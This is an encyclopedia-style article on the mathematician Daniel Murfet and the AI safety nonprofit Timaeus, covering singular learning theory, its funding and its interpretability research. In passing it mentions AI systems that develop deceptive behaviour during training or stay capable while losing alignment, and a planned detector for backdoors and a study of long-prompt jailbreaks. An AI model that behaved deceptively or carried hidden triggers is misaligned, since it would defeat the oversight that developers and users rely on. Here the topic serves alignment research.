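# Daniel Murfet and the AI safety organisation Timaeus

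## How Murfet came to propose singular learning theory for alignment, up to mid-2023

From October 2023, the nonprofit research organisation Timaeus applied singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics, to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, proposed the research agenda that Timaeus set out to test, and he later directed its research. Jesse Hoogland, one of the founders, called Murfet "the one who really put forth this agenda" in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (*Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, 2024).

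A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes these parameters in many small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training data. Nobody picks the final values by hand, and two networks with the same loss may compute their answers in different ways, one of which might fail in situations the training data did not cover. In *Announcing Timaeus* (2023), the founders bet that SLT would lead to a better basic understanding of what such systems learn.

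### From algebraic geometry to Watanabe's book

Murfet trained as an algebraic geometer, studying the shapes that solutions of polynomial equations form, often in many dimensions. Some of his work touched on string theory. He then spent several years on linear logic, a formal logic that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. Proofs in such systems correspond to computer programs, and Murfet began to wonder what happens to that correspondence if a machine learns its programs from data instead of building them by rule. He had friends working on deep learning when he was a postdoctoral researcher in Los Angeles, around 2013, and he followed the field without working in it.

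Murfet began to take it seriously because of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. He noticed that its neural network still played very strong Go without the look-ahead search, so much of what looked like reasoning seemed closer to perception. He also remembers reading a paper on scaling in September 2019 by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese technology company. They had found that the error of neural networks falls along smooth, predictable curves as the training data grow. Such regularities appeared in quite different kinds of network, which suggested to Murfet that there was something universal to study, more worthy of a mathematician's time than the details of one architecture.

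Murfet settled on SLT, a mathematical tool that was already a decade old. Its founder, the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, had published *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* in 2009. *Singular Learning Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of alignment takes place, lists the book as canonical, along with a second textbook from 2018. When Murfet first read the 2009 book, the idea that geometry is useful for statistics struck him as "some kind of crazy theory" and he put the book away, as he told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a long interview from May 2024. His accounts differ on whether this happened before or after the scaling paper, but in both he later returned to the book and it made sense to him.

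He had entered a very small field, made up of Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan. Murfet's website, The Rising Sea, lists a preprint from October 2020, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. A year later, one of his master's students finished a thesis on phase transitions in neural networks, which the student describes on the page *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*. None of this was safety research. Murfet has compared his interest in those years to that of someone who watches the first steam engines and starts to care about thermodynamics. In 2025, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, he said he had started working on SLT a few years before he moved towards AI safety.

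### What singular learning theory describes

SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives every parameter setting a probability and revises those probabilities as data arrive. The revised distribution is called the posterior. Classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings always give different models. This is true when fitting a straight line, for example, because changing the slope changes the predictions. Under that assumption, the posterior simply concentrates around the one best setting in a bell-shaped distribution.

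Neural networks violate the assumption. A common type of artificial neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and blocks negative ones. If the weights going into it are doubled and the weights coming out are halved, the network computes exactly what it did before. This redundancy exists everywhere in the network and does not distinguish one solution from another, but other redundancies do. For example, a solution may not need a neuron with one incoming weight *a* and one outgoing weight *b*. The neuron contributes nothing if either weight is zero, whatever the value of the other. Plotted on a graph, these equally good settings form a cross. The two lines meet at a singularity, a point where the set of equally good settings is not a smooth curve or surface. Watanabe's *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* showed that for models of this kind the classical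 formulas can greatly overstate the complexity of what a model has learned.

Watanabe replaced the classical parameter count with the learning coefficient, written λ. It is defined by the volume of parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, that volume shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ. When λ is low, many changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and the solution is simple in SLT's sense. In easy cases λ is half the number of directions in which the loss rises. Murfet gives an example with ten parameters. If the loss near a solution is a sum of ten squares, it rises in every direction and λ is 5. If it is a sum of eight squares, two directions leave the loss unchanged and λ is 4. This counting fails at a crossing point like the one above, so Watanabe uses resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry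 that changes coordinates until the singularity has a simpler form. Because λ differs from solution to solution, researchers who study trained networks call it the local learning coefficient (LLC).

Accuracy and simplicity then trade off in one approximate formula:

F = nL + λ log n

Here *n* is the number of samples, *L* is the loss per sample, and *F* is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the posterior probability of a region of parameter space, so regions with lower *F* are more probable. The loss term grows in proportion to *n*, while the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Complexity therefore matters a lot when data are scarce, but with enough data the region with lower loss is more probable.

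An invented example shows the consequence. Solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5. Solution B is slightly more accurate, with a loss of 0.09, but much more complex, with λ = 20. With natural logarithms:

| Samples (*n*) | *F* of A | *F* of B | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 | A |
| 14,400 | 1,487.9 | 1,487.5 | nearly equal |
| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,230.3 | B |

The posterior favours A until *n* is about 14,400 and B from then on. The switch is quick because *F* is a logarithm. At 13,800 samples the odds are nearly 150 to 1 for A, and at 14,900 they are about 130 to 1 for B. This switch is a phase transition in the sense of SLT. It changes which solution a Bayesian should believe in, while the solutions and their losses stay the same.

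The formula leaves out smaller terms, and Murfet warned Filan that these can matter at the sample sizes of real experiments. A larger gap between theory and practice is that SLT describes how a posterior shifts as samples accumulate, whereas engineers train a single network by SGD and watch its loss over time. A sudden drop in that loss may or may not be related to a phase transition, and nobody has proved that the two kinds of learning go through the same stages.

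### From "no" to a plan

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later one of the founders of Timaeus, emailed Murfet to ask what SLT could contribute to alignment. Gietelink Oldenziel got no reply to his first email and tried again. Murfet answered that he did not think the theory was useful for alignment. The alignment work he could readily follow as a mathematician, such as that of Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, seemed to him far from statistical learning theory, and SLT seemed far from the networks that people were worried about.

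Murfet's doubts went further than SLT. Gietelink Oldenziel published an edited interview with him in early 2023, though some of it seems to be older, since it mentions the systems people were training in 2021. Murfet said that he did not think alignment was necessarily possible. He found the case for danger short and robust: scaling would probably produce very capable systems, and once many capable agents compete for resources, some of them will do badly. The proposals for safety, such as escaping a race between developers or keeping a single powerful system securely confined, seemed to him to depend on luck. He did not go as far as calling himself a pessimist. Asked whether deep mathematics could help, he said that it was "not yet obvious to me". But he expected there to be a general theory of intelligence as fundamental as physics, and said this was why he studied SLT.

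Murfet had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on the control of machines and thought the problem serious but remote, because AI did not work. By 2020 he could no longer think it remote. An essay that year on the scaling hypothesis by the writer Gwern Branwen pushed him to draw practical conclusions from scaling curves he already believed in, and so did the ability of OpenAI's GPT-3 to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student, got him reading the safety literature. Murfet saw mathematics as a wall to which each generation adds bricks, and thought his own work added some of them years or decades early. If machines would soon do the same work in seconds for a few cents, he had much less reason to do it. By Murfet's account, Gietelink Oldenziel's question made him connect two beliefs he had kept separate, that uncontrolled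 AI would be dangerous and that AI was going to work.

The resulting "SLT for Alignment Plan" grew out of seminars at metauni, an online learning community that Murfet had founded and that met in virtual spaces on the game platform Roblox. In 2023, he, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden posted a funding proposal on Manifund, a website for financing charitable projects. The proposal describes the plan as a sketch of the links between SLT and mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out what the components of a trained network do. Murfet's guiding analogy was with developmental biology. Embryologists understand an organism by following the stages in which it forms, and phase transitions might mark comparable stages in a network.

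### Deep and shallow patterns

Murfet gave his fullest explanation of why this should bear on alignment to Filan, a year after the plan. He began by observing that networks of different sizes, and from different training runs, seem to learn similar internal representations. They have their data in common, so the structure of the data probably determines much of the structure of the model. The main alignment techniques also work through data. Developers train a model further on human ratings of its answers, or on examples of safe conduct, and hope that it acquires the character they want.

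It then matters which patterns a network learns deeply. Arithmetic explains many things in the world, so a system that learns from the world is pushed to learn it again and again. Murfet suspects that the same is true of reasoning and planning, but not of the behaviour developers add at the end of training. When a model meets circumstances that its training data did not prepare it for, the shallower structures may be the ones that fail, which would leave the system capable but no longer aligned. Murfet took the outline of this argument from a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, who wrote that capabilities generalise further than alignment does. Murfet thinks the essay identifies the core technical problem.

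Murfet called his account of how SLT might help a motivating story without much support so far, and that seems right. His best evidence comes from deep linear networks, simplified networks whose layers only multiply and add, which tend to learn the strongest patterns in their data first. But his argument depends on deep patterns lasting longest when the data change, and a pattern learned early may not be durable. The value of λ doesn't settle this either, because it measures how much slack a solution has on the present data, while the danger comes from a change in the data. Murfet accepted that researchers would have to develop further quantities to measure how well a given structure survives such a change.

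### The 2023 summit

The plan reached a wider group that summer through a summit in Berkeley, California. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, gave the dates as 19 June to 1 July, but the organisers' announcement, *Singularities against the singularity*, gives 2 July as the last day. The first week consisted of online tutorials on thermodynamics, algebraic geometry and SLT for people with a technical degree. In the second week participants met in person for research talks and worked through the geometry behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of how small networks pack many features into few neurons. Watanabe gave the keynote. According to the organisers' proposal on Manifund, about 40 people attended in person and about 140 took part online, a large turnout for a subject that had recently had a handful of specialists.

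The meeting led to a research agenda, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, which appeared in July 2023. Its central conjecture is that most of the abrupt changes researchers had reported during training are phase transitions in the sense of SLT. It acknowledges that the two seem different, since a training run resembles a single particle and physics has no notion of a phase transition in a single particle. It argues that they are linked because the shape of the loss landscape governs both the path of SGD and where the posterior concentrates. If the conjecture held, researchers could detect a transition as it happened, trace it to particular weights, and perhaps stop training before a dangerous capability or deceptive behaviour had formed.

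The agenda also lists ways it could fail. Transitions might be too rare, with most structure building up gradually, or so frequent that following them simplifies nothing. Each might involve most of the network. The structures that form might also be too isolated from one another to give a picture of the whole. The team gave itself six months to analyse known examples and find out whether the approach was viable. A reviewer later argued beneath the post that the agenda should not have centred on phase transitions, because SLT's greatest promise lay in explaining why networks generalise to new data at all. To do that, the reviewer wrote, SLT still needed a way to connect ideal Bayesian learning to SGD and an account of what makes particular architectures special.

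## The founding of Timaeus, Murfet's position in it and its funding, 2023 to 2025

### The launch

Planning for Timaeus began in June 2023, the month the Berkeley summit opened. On 22 October, van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel posted *Announcing Timaeus* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A slightly different version appeared on LessWrong and its sister site for technical work, the Alignment Forum. The organisation is named after a dialogue in which Plato matches the elements with regular solids such as the cube. Murfet told The Cognitive Revolution that Plato's theory was completely wrong, but was the first case of someone thinking mathematics might explain the natural world.

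Hoogland became executive director. He had a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and had co-founded a health-technology start-up before entering AI safety through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. His supervisor there was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Van Wingerden, who had the same degree from Amsterdam and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, took charge of operations and finances. Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, handled strategy and outreach. He had in effect been doing that job already, having emailed Murfet and written a series of LessWrong posts with Hoogland. According to the team's proposal on Manifund, alignment researchers first learned from these posts what SLT might offer them.

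Timaeus had no office. Its members worked through online seminars and a Discord server, and met at events such as a retreat in Amsterdam in September 2023 and a hackathon in Melbourne the next month. At first, the fiscal sponsor Ashgro received grants on Timaeus's behalf.

### What Murfet was

The documents differ on Murfet's position. The 2023 proposal lists him in a core team of four. Timaeus's announcement on the EA Forum names the same four people, with Murfet first, as Research Director. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, *Announcing Timaeus* lists only three core team members and, in a separate sentence, credits Murfet with establishing the research agenda "that we are contributing to". Neither version includes him among the advisers, who were Hubinger and David Dalrymple, a safety researcher better known as davidad.

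An exchange beneath the LessWrong version suggests that Murfet was helping to build Timaeus as well as supplying ideas. A reader asked what Timaeus needed besides money. The reply is evidently Murfet's, since the writer mentions running an academic research group and calls the University of Melbourne "my institution". He wrote that he knew how to supervise students, but that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem". He wanted to meet people who had run research groups spread over several places, or who had balanced fundamental research against product development. He was also taking advice within the university, but Timaeus was not a purely academic organisation and his colleagues' experience did not cover all the hard parts.

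In 2024, however, Timaeus wrote about Murfet as an outside collaborator. In February it reported that it was still working closely with his research group in Melbourne. Its mid-2024 funding appeal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, credits him with originating developmental interpretability, but lists his affiliation as the University of Melbourne and Hoogland's as Timaeus. In 2025 The Cognitive Revolution introduced Murfet and Hoogland as the founders. MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* describes Hoogland as co-founder and executive director, while Murfet's MATS profile gives his title as Director of Research and does not call him a founder.

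All of this is consistent with Murfet having originated the science and been a working partner from early on, while keeping his university job until 2025. Whether he held a formal office at Timaeus before then is unsettled, because the two versions of its own announcement disagree. Calling him a founder is reasonable if the word covers the person whose programme the organisation existed to carry out, but less well supported if it means someone who set the organisation up.

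### The first grant and its conditions

Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", who pass the money on to projects they believe in. Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch led the grant for the six-month test of developmental interpretability. Weinberg offered to add 10% to what others put in, and Hubinger accepted. The total was $142,000 according to the announcement and $145,000 according to a later update from Timaeus.

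The backers already knew the applicants. Hubinger had supervised Hoogland and became an adviser to Timaeus, and Kidd co-directed MATS. Such ties are common in a field this small, but they make the grant better evidence of confidence in the people than of an independent assessment of the mathematics. Austin Chen of Manifund later recalled that Timaeus was among the projects that most excited the regrantors that year. Hoogland said, in a remark printed in *When you donate can matter more than where*, that the grant was the first research funding the applicants received and that it let them start months earlier.

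In return, the applicants promised a confidential assessment of whether their research might speed up the development of more capable AI. Understanding how networks learn could also help people train stronger ones. The applicants thought the risk was quite low for the next year but were less sure about the longer term. They declined to describe how they thought it might happen. They set aside part of the grant for a fellowship to study the question. In October they added that they would have "institutional forms" for handling the risk in place by the end of the research sprint.

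A LessWrong reader then asked whether Timaeus would consider not publishing by default. The team answered that this was already its policy and that it decided project by project. The 2024 appeal describes the same approach, in which Timaeus usually publishes in conferences and journals and assesses the risks of each project. Outsiders have to rely on the team's judgement because they cannot check the conclusions of a confidential assessment.

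### From short runways to a full budget

Larger sums came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the main donors to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) asks a panel of evaluators how Tallinn and other donors should divide their money. In the second half of 2023 it recommended $426,000 for Timaeus, on top of $29,400 that Tallinn was giving through a parallel programme, Lightspeed Grants. The same round included $20,000 for the organisers of the SLT summit.

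The grants and recommendations with published amounts are:

| Date | Source | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $142,000 or $145,000 | six-month test of the agenda |
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through two programmes | $455,400 | general support |
| Mid-2024 | Manifund appeal | $80,680 | $670,000 sought |
| Second half of 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $343,000 | general support |
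| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | two grants for operating expenses |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $276,000 | $206,000 of it a matching pledge |

For more than a year Timaeus was close to running out of money. At the launch the founders hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024, if the research went as they expected. In February 2024 they had enough to last until October and were paying well below the usual rates in AI safety, and they warned that they would eventually lose good researchers as a result. By the middle of the year they had raised a total of $800,000 and could continue until 1 January 2025. That total included grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which together came to roughly $200,000 if Tallinn's donations arrived in full.

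In its 2024 appeal, Timaeus asked for $670,000 to spend over eight months on applying the LLC to practical safety questions, such as how deeply safety training changes a model. More than half of the budget, $355,000, was for researchers and research assistants, and $55,000 was for computing.

Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, supported Timaeus because he thought it had quickly assembled a strong team that worked well together. He also gave it some credit for popularising the study of networks over the course of training. But he did not understand SLT well enough to judge whether it would work, and he was somewhat sceptical of such approaches because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little. He expected the team to notice and move on if SLT turned out to be a dead end. Like the regrantors a year earlier, Gleave knew the people he was backing.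 He disclosed that he advised Timaeus informally and that Hoogland worked from FAR AI's shared office.

The appeal brought in $80,680, about an eighth of what the team wanted. Hoogland closed the project in August 2026 and wrote that they had not tried to complete all four proposed studies, partly because of the shortfall and partly because their priorities had changed. They did not build the planned detector for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) or carry out the study of jailbreaks that work by filling a long prompt with examples. They put their effort first into a project on evaluating models with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that also became one of their funders.

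Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, made two grants to Timaeus that together came to more than ten times the original Manifund money. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), a notice from the foundation that finances much of Open Philanthropy's giving, dates the award to January 2025. In its listing, Open Philanthropy justified the grants on the grounds that SLT might help explain how training data and a model's architecture determine how the model generalises, which could be valuable for alignment. In February 2025 Timaeus put its funding for that year at around $2.5 million. If Open Philanthropy meant both grants entirely for 2025, it supplied over 60% of that total.

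Tallinn continued to fund Timaeus. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $343,000 for Timaeus, still through Ashgro. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names the recipient as Timaeus Research Inc., its own legal entity. The 2025 recommendation was smaller, and three-quarters of it depended on outside donors giving money for Tallinn to match.

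Timaeus's funding was still short-term in January 2026, when it advertised for research scientists and engineers on hourly contracts. The contracts were tied to grants of six months to a year, and Timaeus could not commit to anything longer until it had confirmed further funding. The advertisement from that spring lists Coefficient Giving and the UK AI Security Institute among the organisation's funders.

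### The staff and the Melbourne group

Timaeus counts four people as its original team. By the launch it had begun to hire research assistants, starting with Sai Niranjan and George Wang. In mid-2024 it had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff, and by February 2025 it had eight people and expected to grow to as many as twelve. At the start of 2025 it sought a research lead, two research scientists and an engineer, at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. By the spring of 2026 it had a team of about 20, mostly in Berkeley, Melbourne and London.

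Those numbers exclude much of the early workforce. The EA Forum announcement names 13 outside collaborators, six of them at the University of Melbourne: the statistician Susan Wei and five doctoral students, Edmund Lau, Zhongtian Chen, Ben Gerraty, Rohan Hitchcock and Will Troiani. Lau and Chen were the lead authors of the first two papers Timaeus listed as its outputs, one on estimating the learning coefficient and the other on phase transitions in a small network. Wei and Murfet co-wrote both.

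In a review of its first four months, Timaeus noted that those two papers were mostly or entirely complete before the launch, so they can't be credited to the first grant. They were the work of an existing university group, and they gave the new organisation something to show funders. The third paper on its list was by Zach Furman of Timaeus and Lau. Hoogland and Wang wrote the fourth with Murfet, Wei, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and Liam Carroll. Farrugia-Roberts and Carroll were independent researchers when they worked on it, but by mid-2024 both were partly affiliated with Timaeus. Carroll also had a post at the Gradient Institute, a Sydney nonprofit that shared the cost of some projects.

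The founders also argued that AI safety lacked senior researchers and mentors, and that SLT could draw in established mathematicians and physicists. In late 2024 they planned to pilot a course at Melbourne called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety", modelled on the methods courses that physics students take.

For about its first year, Timaeus was a nonprofit with a few hundred thousand dollars and help from a professor and several doctoral students whom the university presumably supported. This helps explain how it produced so much so quickly, but it also left the organisation dependent on a research director, or partner, with a full-time job elsewhere. In February 2024 Timaeus said its main shortage was of senior researchers who could set research directions and lead projects.

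### Murfet leaves the university

In April 2024 Murfet's University of Melbourne staff page, *Dr Daniel MURFET*, was long out of date. It listed mathematical logic, algebraic geometry and topological field theories as his research interests, but not learning theory or AI. He gave up his post at Melbourne early in 2025. In his MATS profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, he writes that he "left academia to direct research at Timaeus on AI safety". Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, said that the professorship was tenured. When Murfet left it, Timaeus had just secured its first budget of more than a million dollars.

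The profile states a purpose for the move but gives no argument for it. Hoogland described it similarly in 2026, writing that Murfet "left tenure to pioneer SLT for alignment". When Labenz asked how the organisation had come together, and mentioned being intrigued by the resignation, Murfet began his answer with Plato. The nearest thing to a personal reason is his earlier remark about machines taking over mathematical work. But he made that remark to explain why he took up alignment, and he had worked on alignment for more than a year while holding a university chair.

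Open Philanthropy's funding may have contributed to Murfet's departure. The award and his departure both came in the first months of 2025, and without a budget of that size Timaeus could hardly have offered a professor a secure alternative. However, Open Philanthropy gave its grants for general operating costs and did not tie them to his appointment.

Murfet's title was Director of Research, although Hoogland has also called him Head of Research. By January 2026, research scientists reported to Murfet or to the leader of their project, while engineers reported to van Wingerden, who had moved from operations and finances to become Director of Engineering.

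## How Murfet shaped the research, from phase transitions to susceptibilities, 2023 to 2026

### Two kinds of phase transition

Timaeus started from a bet that many of the important structures in neural networks form in phase transitions. In *Announcing Timaeus*, the founders treated it as established that such transitions occur, but admitted that they did not know how common the transitions were or whether they made a good target for alignment. A reader on the Alignment Forum asked whether the transitions occur in anything larger than a toy network.

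Many loss curves are S-shaped, with the loss staying flat, dropping steeply and then flattening again. The reader suspected that such a drop often has a more ordinary cause than a phase transition. An attention head, the part of a language model that carries information from one word to another, has several sets of weights that are useful only together. While all of them are poor, improving one barely helps. Once they are roughly in place, each improvement makes the next more effective, and the loss falls quickly.

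Murfet replied by separating two meanings of the term. A dynamical transition happens in a single training run, when SGD moves from the influence of one critical point, where the loss surface is level, to that of another with lower loss. A Bayesian transition is the switch in the posterior that SLT describes. He agreed that the connection was not obvious, but critical points of the loss matter in both cases, so one can ask whether a given dynamical transition has a Bayesian one "standing behind it". He wrote that, with enough samples, the only real obstacle is that the LLC has to be higher at the later solution than at the earlier one. The free energy formula implies that if the later solution had both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the posterior would favour it at every sample size and there would be no switch.

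This made part of the dispute a question of measurement. Zhongtian Chen, Murfet and their co-authors had already compared the coefficients in a toy model of superposition. Murfet conceded that nobody had established that Bayesian transitions occur in larger networks, although he was reasonably confident that they do. He also said the programme might fail if the large transitions were easy to see without any new theory, while the ones that matter for alignment were so small that finding them would take enormous amounts of computing.

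### How to estimate the LLC

Nobody can directly compute the volume that defines λ for a large network. Lau's paper with Wei and Murfet made it practical to estimate λ instead. The method starts at the trained network and takes many small steps. Each step follows the slope of the loss downwards, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back towards the starting point. This procedure, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, wanders around the solution and approximately samples the posterior near it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give the resulting estimate, which in words is:

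λ ≈ *nβ* × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

Here *n* is again the number of data points, and *β* controls how far the sampler strays. Murfet's example with ten parameters shows why this works. If the loss is a sum of ten squares, each direction adds 1/(2*nβ*) to the average loss. Together they add 5/(*nβ*), so the estimate is 5. If two of the directions were flat, they would add nothing and the estimate would be 4. Counting directions fails at a singularity, but the sampler can still measure the average loss there.

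Timaeus reported accurate estimates of the LLC in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the exact values are known from theory. By February 2025 it had estimated the LLC in models with billions of parameters, and a few hundred samples often gave consistent results. Consistent estimates can still all be wrong in the same way, and nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model to check them against. The definition of the LLC also assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which is generally not true during training. Murfet has written that sensible estimates seem possible even at saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions, but that "the theory hasn't caught up yet".

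### From transitions to stages

Hoogland led the main test of the founding bet, a 2024 study of two small transformers (the architecture behind most language models). Murfet was the last of its six authors, and a journal version followed in 2025. The first transformer was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, trained for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large text collection. The second had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its prompt. The team estimated the LLC throughout training and used its rises and falls to look for stages that were not visible in the loss.

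They distinguished five stages in the language model and linked them to patterns in the text. Early on, the model learned which words commonly follow which. Later it learned induction, predicting "cat" after "the" if "the cat" had appeared earlier. Previous researchers had treated the arrival of induction as one event, visible as a bump in the loss curve. Using the LLC, they divided it into two stages. In the first, some heads began to attend to the previous word, while the LLC fell and the loss barely changed. In the second, the rest of the circuit formed, the loss fell and the LLC rose.

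Murfet had given a reason to expect such hidden changes. The loss is an average over thousands of subtasks, so it may hardly change when a model forms a new circuit that matters for one of them. But the first of the two induction stages does not fit his condition for a Bayesian transition, which requires the LLC to rise, although it does fit the more general principle that the posterior favours the simpler of two equally accurate solutions. Timaeus nonetheless described the newly found transitions as consistent with Bayesian phase transitions.

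From early 2024, Timaeus called the transitions "developmental stages", because they were not necessarily fast when counted in training steps. The team expected enough structure to form in such stages for the approach to be worthwhile, but did not predict that all of it would. The new wording matched the data better, but it was also harder to disprove than the definite prediction of an abrupt change in the posterior, because most learning processes will show stages of some sort if one measures enough quantities.

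George Wang next led work with Murfet and others on a refined LLC, to address the worry that transitions might happen all over a large network at once. The refined LLC measures the complexity of a single component, such as one attention head, on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code. It showed heads taking on separate roles over training. Hoogland told Filan that the team had used it to find a previously unknown circuit, the multigram circuit.

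All of these studies depend on the connection between Bayesian learning and SGD, and a 2025 study led by Liam Carroll offers some of the better evidence for it. The team trained transformers on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of tasks. Networks memorised the tasks when there were few of them, while networks given many tasks learned a general method. In between, networks learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorisation. According to Timaeus, the LLC of the memorising solution rose with the number of tasks, until that solution became too complex for the networks to learn. The same trade-off between accuracy and simplicity governs the Bayesian posterior, but these networks learned by ordinary training. The comparison remains an analogy, because training steps have to stand in for the number of samples in Watanabe's formula.

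### From watching training to choosing data

In February 2025 Simon Pepin Lehalleur, a mathematician in Amsterdam, published the position paper *You Are What You Eat* with Hoogland, Murfet and others. It connects four kinds of structure in what Timaeus calls the S4 correspondence. Patterns in the training data, together with the network's architecture, determine the shape of the loss landscape. The landscape and the training method determine the path of learning. That path determines which algorithms the network learns, and these determine how it behaves on new inputs.

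The 2023 agenda had concentrated on observing the path a model takes as it learns. If the whole chain holds, researchers can also try to work backwards from the algorithm they want to the data that would produce it. Timaeus called these two tasks "reading" and "writing". Writing is closer to existing alignment training, in which developers choose data largely by looking at the model's answers rather than how it computes them. Timaeus expected writing to take two years or more to produce robust alignment methods.

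The S4 correspondence is a set of hypotheses, with some links much weaker than others. The loss depends on the data by definition, but it is far less certain that researchers can recover an algorithm from the shape of the landscape around it. Murfet and Will Troiani, one of the Melbourne doctoral students, named this hypothesis structural Bayesianism in *Programs as Singularities* (2025), and the tools that followed depend on it.

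### Susceptibilities

The LLC gives one number for a whole network, and the refined LLC gives one for each component and type of data. Susceptibilities go down to individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A susceptibility measures how one component would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the training data.

Measuring this directly would mean altering the data again and again, but a result from statistical physics makes that unnecessary. Call the average loss *L* and the loss on the chosen token ℓ. Giving that token a small extra weight *h* changes the total loss to *L* + *h*(ℓ − *L*). The posterior then shifts towards parameter settings that do relatively well on the token. Let φ be some measurement of the component. The rate at which the posterior average of φ changes with *h*, divided by *nβ*, is the susceptibility:

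χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − *L*)

The covariance on the right involves only the original posterior, so researchers can estimate it without changing the data. They sample around the trained network, as they do for the LLC, and record how φ and ℓ fluctuate together. For an attention head, they vary only the head's weights, and φ is the resulting rise in the average loss. If those variations affect the chosen token just as they affect the average token, χ is zero.

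*Structural Inference* (2025), with Garrett Baker as lead author and Murfet again as last author, introduced the method for neural networks. The team applied it to the 3-million-parameter model from the stages study. The model has 16 attention heads, so each token gets a list of 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The team took 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and looked for the main directions in which the lists varied. The second direction had word endings at one end and induction patterns at the other, and it also separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. The analysis therefore matched a circuit with the data it responds to. Researchers already knew of this circuit, so the result shows that the method works in a familiar case but is weaker evidence that it can find unfamiliar mechanisms.

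Wang, Baker, Andrew Gordon and Murfet then followed the susceptibilities through training in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025). They mapped each token as a point, with tokens of similar susceptibilities placed close together. The cloud of points thickened in one direction as the induction circuit formed. It also developed a "fin" of spaces and line breaks, ordered by how many other such tokens came just before each one. Maps of this type can distort distances. In later work the team treated them as illustrations and did not base any claim on them alone.

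That later work moved to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. They found 510 interpretable clusters. For example, a full stop inside a decimal number belongs to a different cluster from one that ends a sentence. They proposed that tokens cluster when they follow their contexts for similar reasons. They also proved that a token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to underlying patterns in the data. Nobody can compute those patterns exactly for real text, so matching a given cluster to a pattern is still a conjecture.

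Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to split a network's internal activity into interpretable parts. The autoencoders were trained on Pythia-70M, a larger model, so the agreement is unlikely to be specific to one network. The unmatched clusters may capture structure that autoencoders miss, or they may mean little. Gordon and colleagues also found that the clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is evidence that the patterns are real, although searching for new clusters in the larger models would be a stronger test.

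### Patterning

Wang and Murfet turned the method around in January 2026. Arrange the susceptibilities in a table χ, with a row for each measurement of the model and a column for each possible change to the data. A small change *dh* in the data then produces a change *dμ* in the model:

*dμ* = χ *dh*

To pattern a model, researchers choose the change they want in the model, *dμ*, and solve for the change to the data, *dh*, that would produce it. Many changes to the data may give the same result, so they take the smallest one. If no available change to the data affects a property, patterning cannot change it.

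For their first experiment, Wang and Murfet returned to the 3-million-parameter model. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to induction, then trained new models in which those tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four models at each setting. At zero, the induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At two and four they formed earlier, and the models with fourfold weighting often had three such heads instead of the usual one or two. A model without induction examples would not be expected to learn induction, so the useful finding is that the susceptibilities picked out the right tokens. The intervention was not perfectly targeted, since removing those tokens also changed the model's responses to numbers, word fragments and opening brackets.

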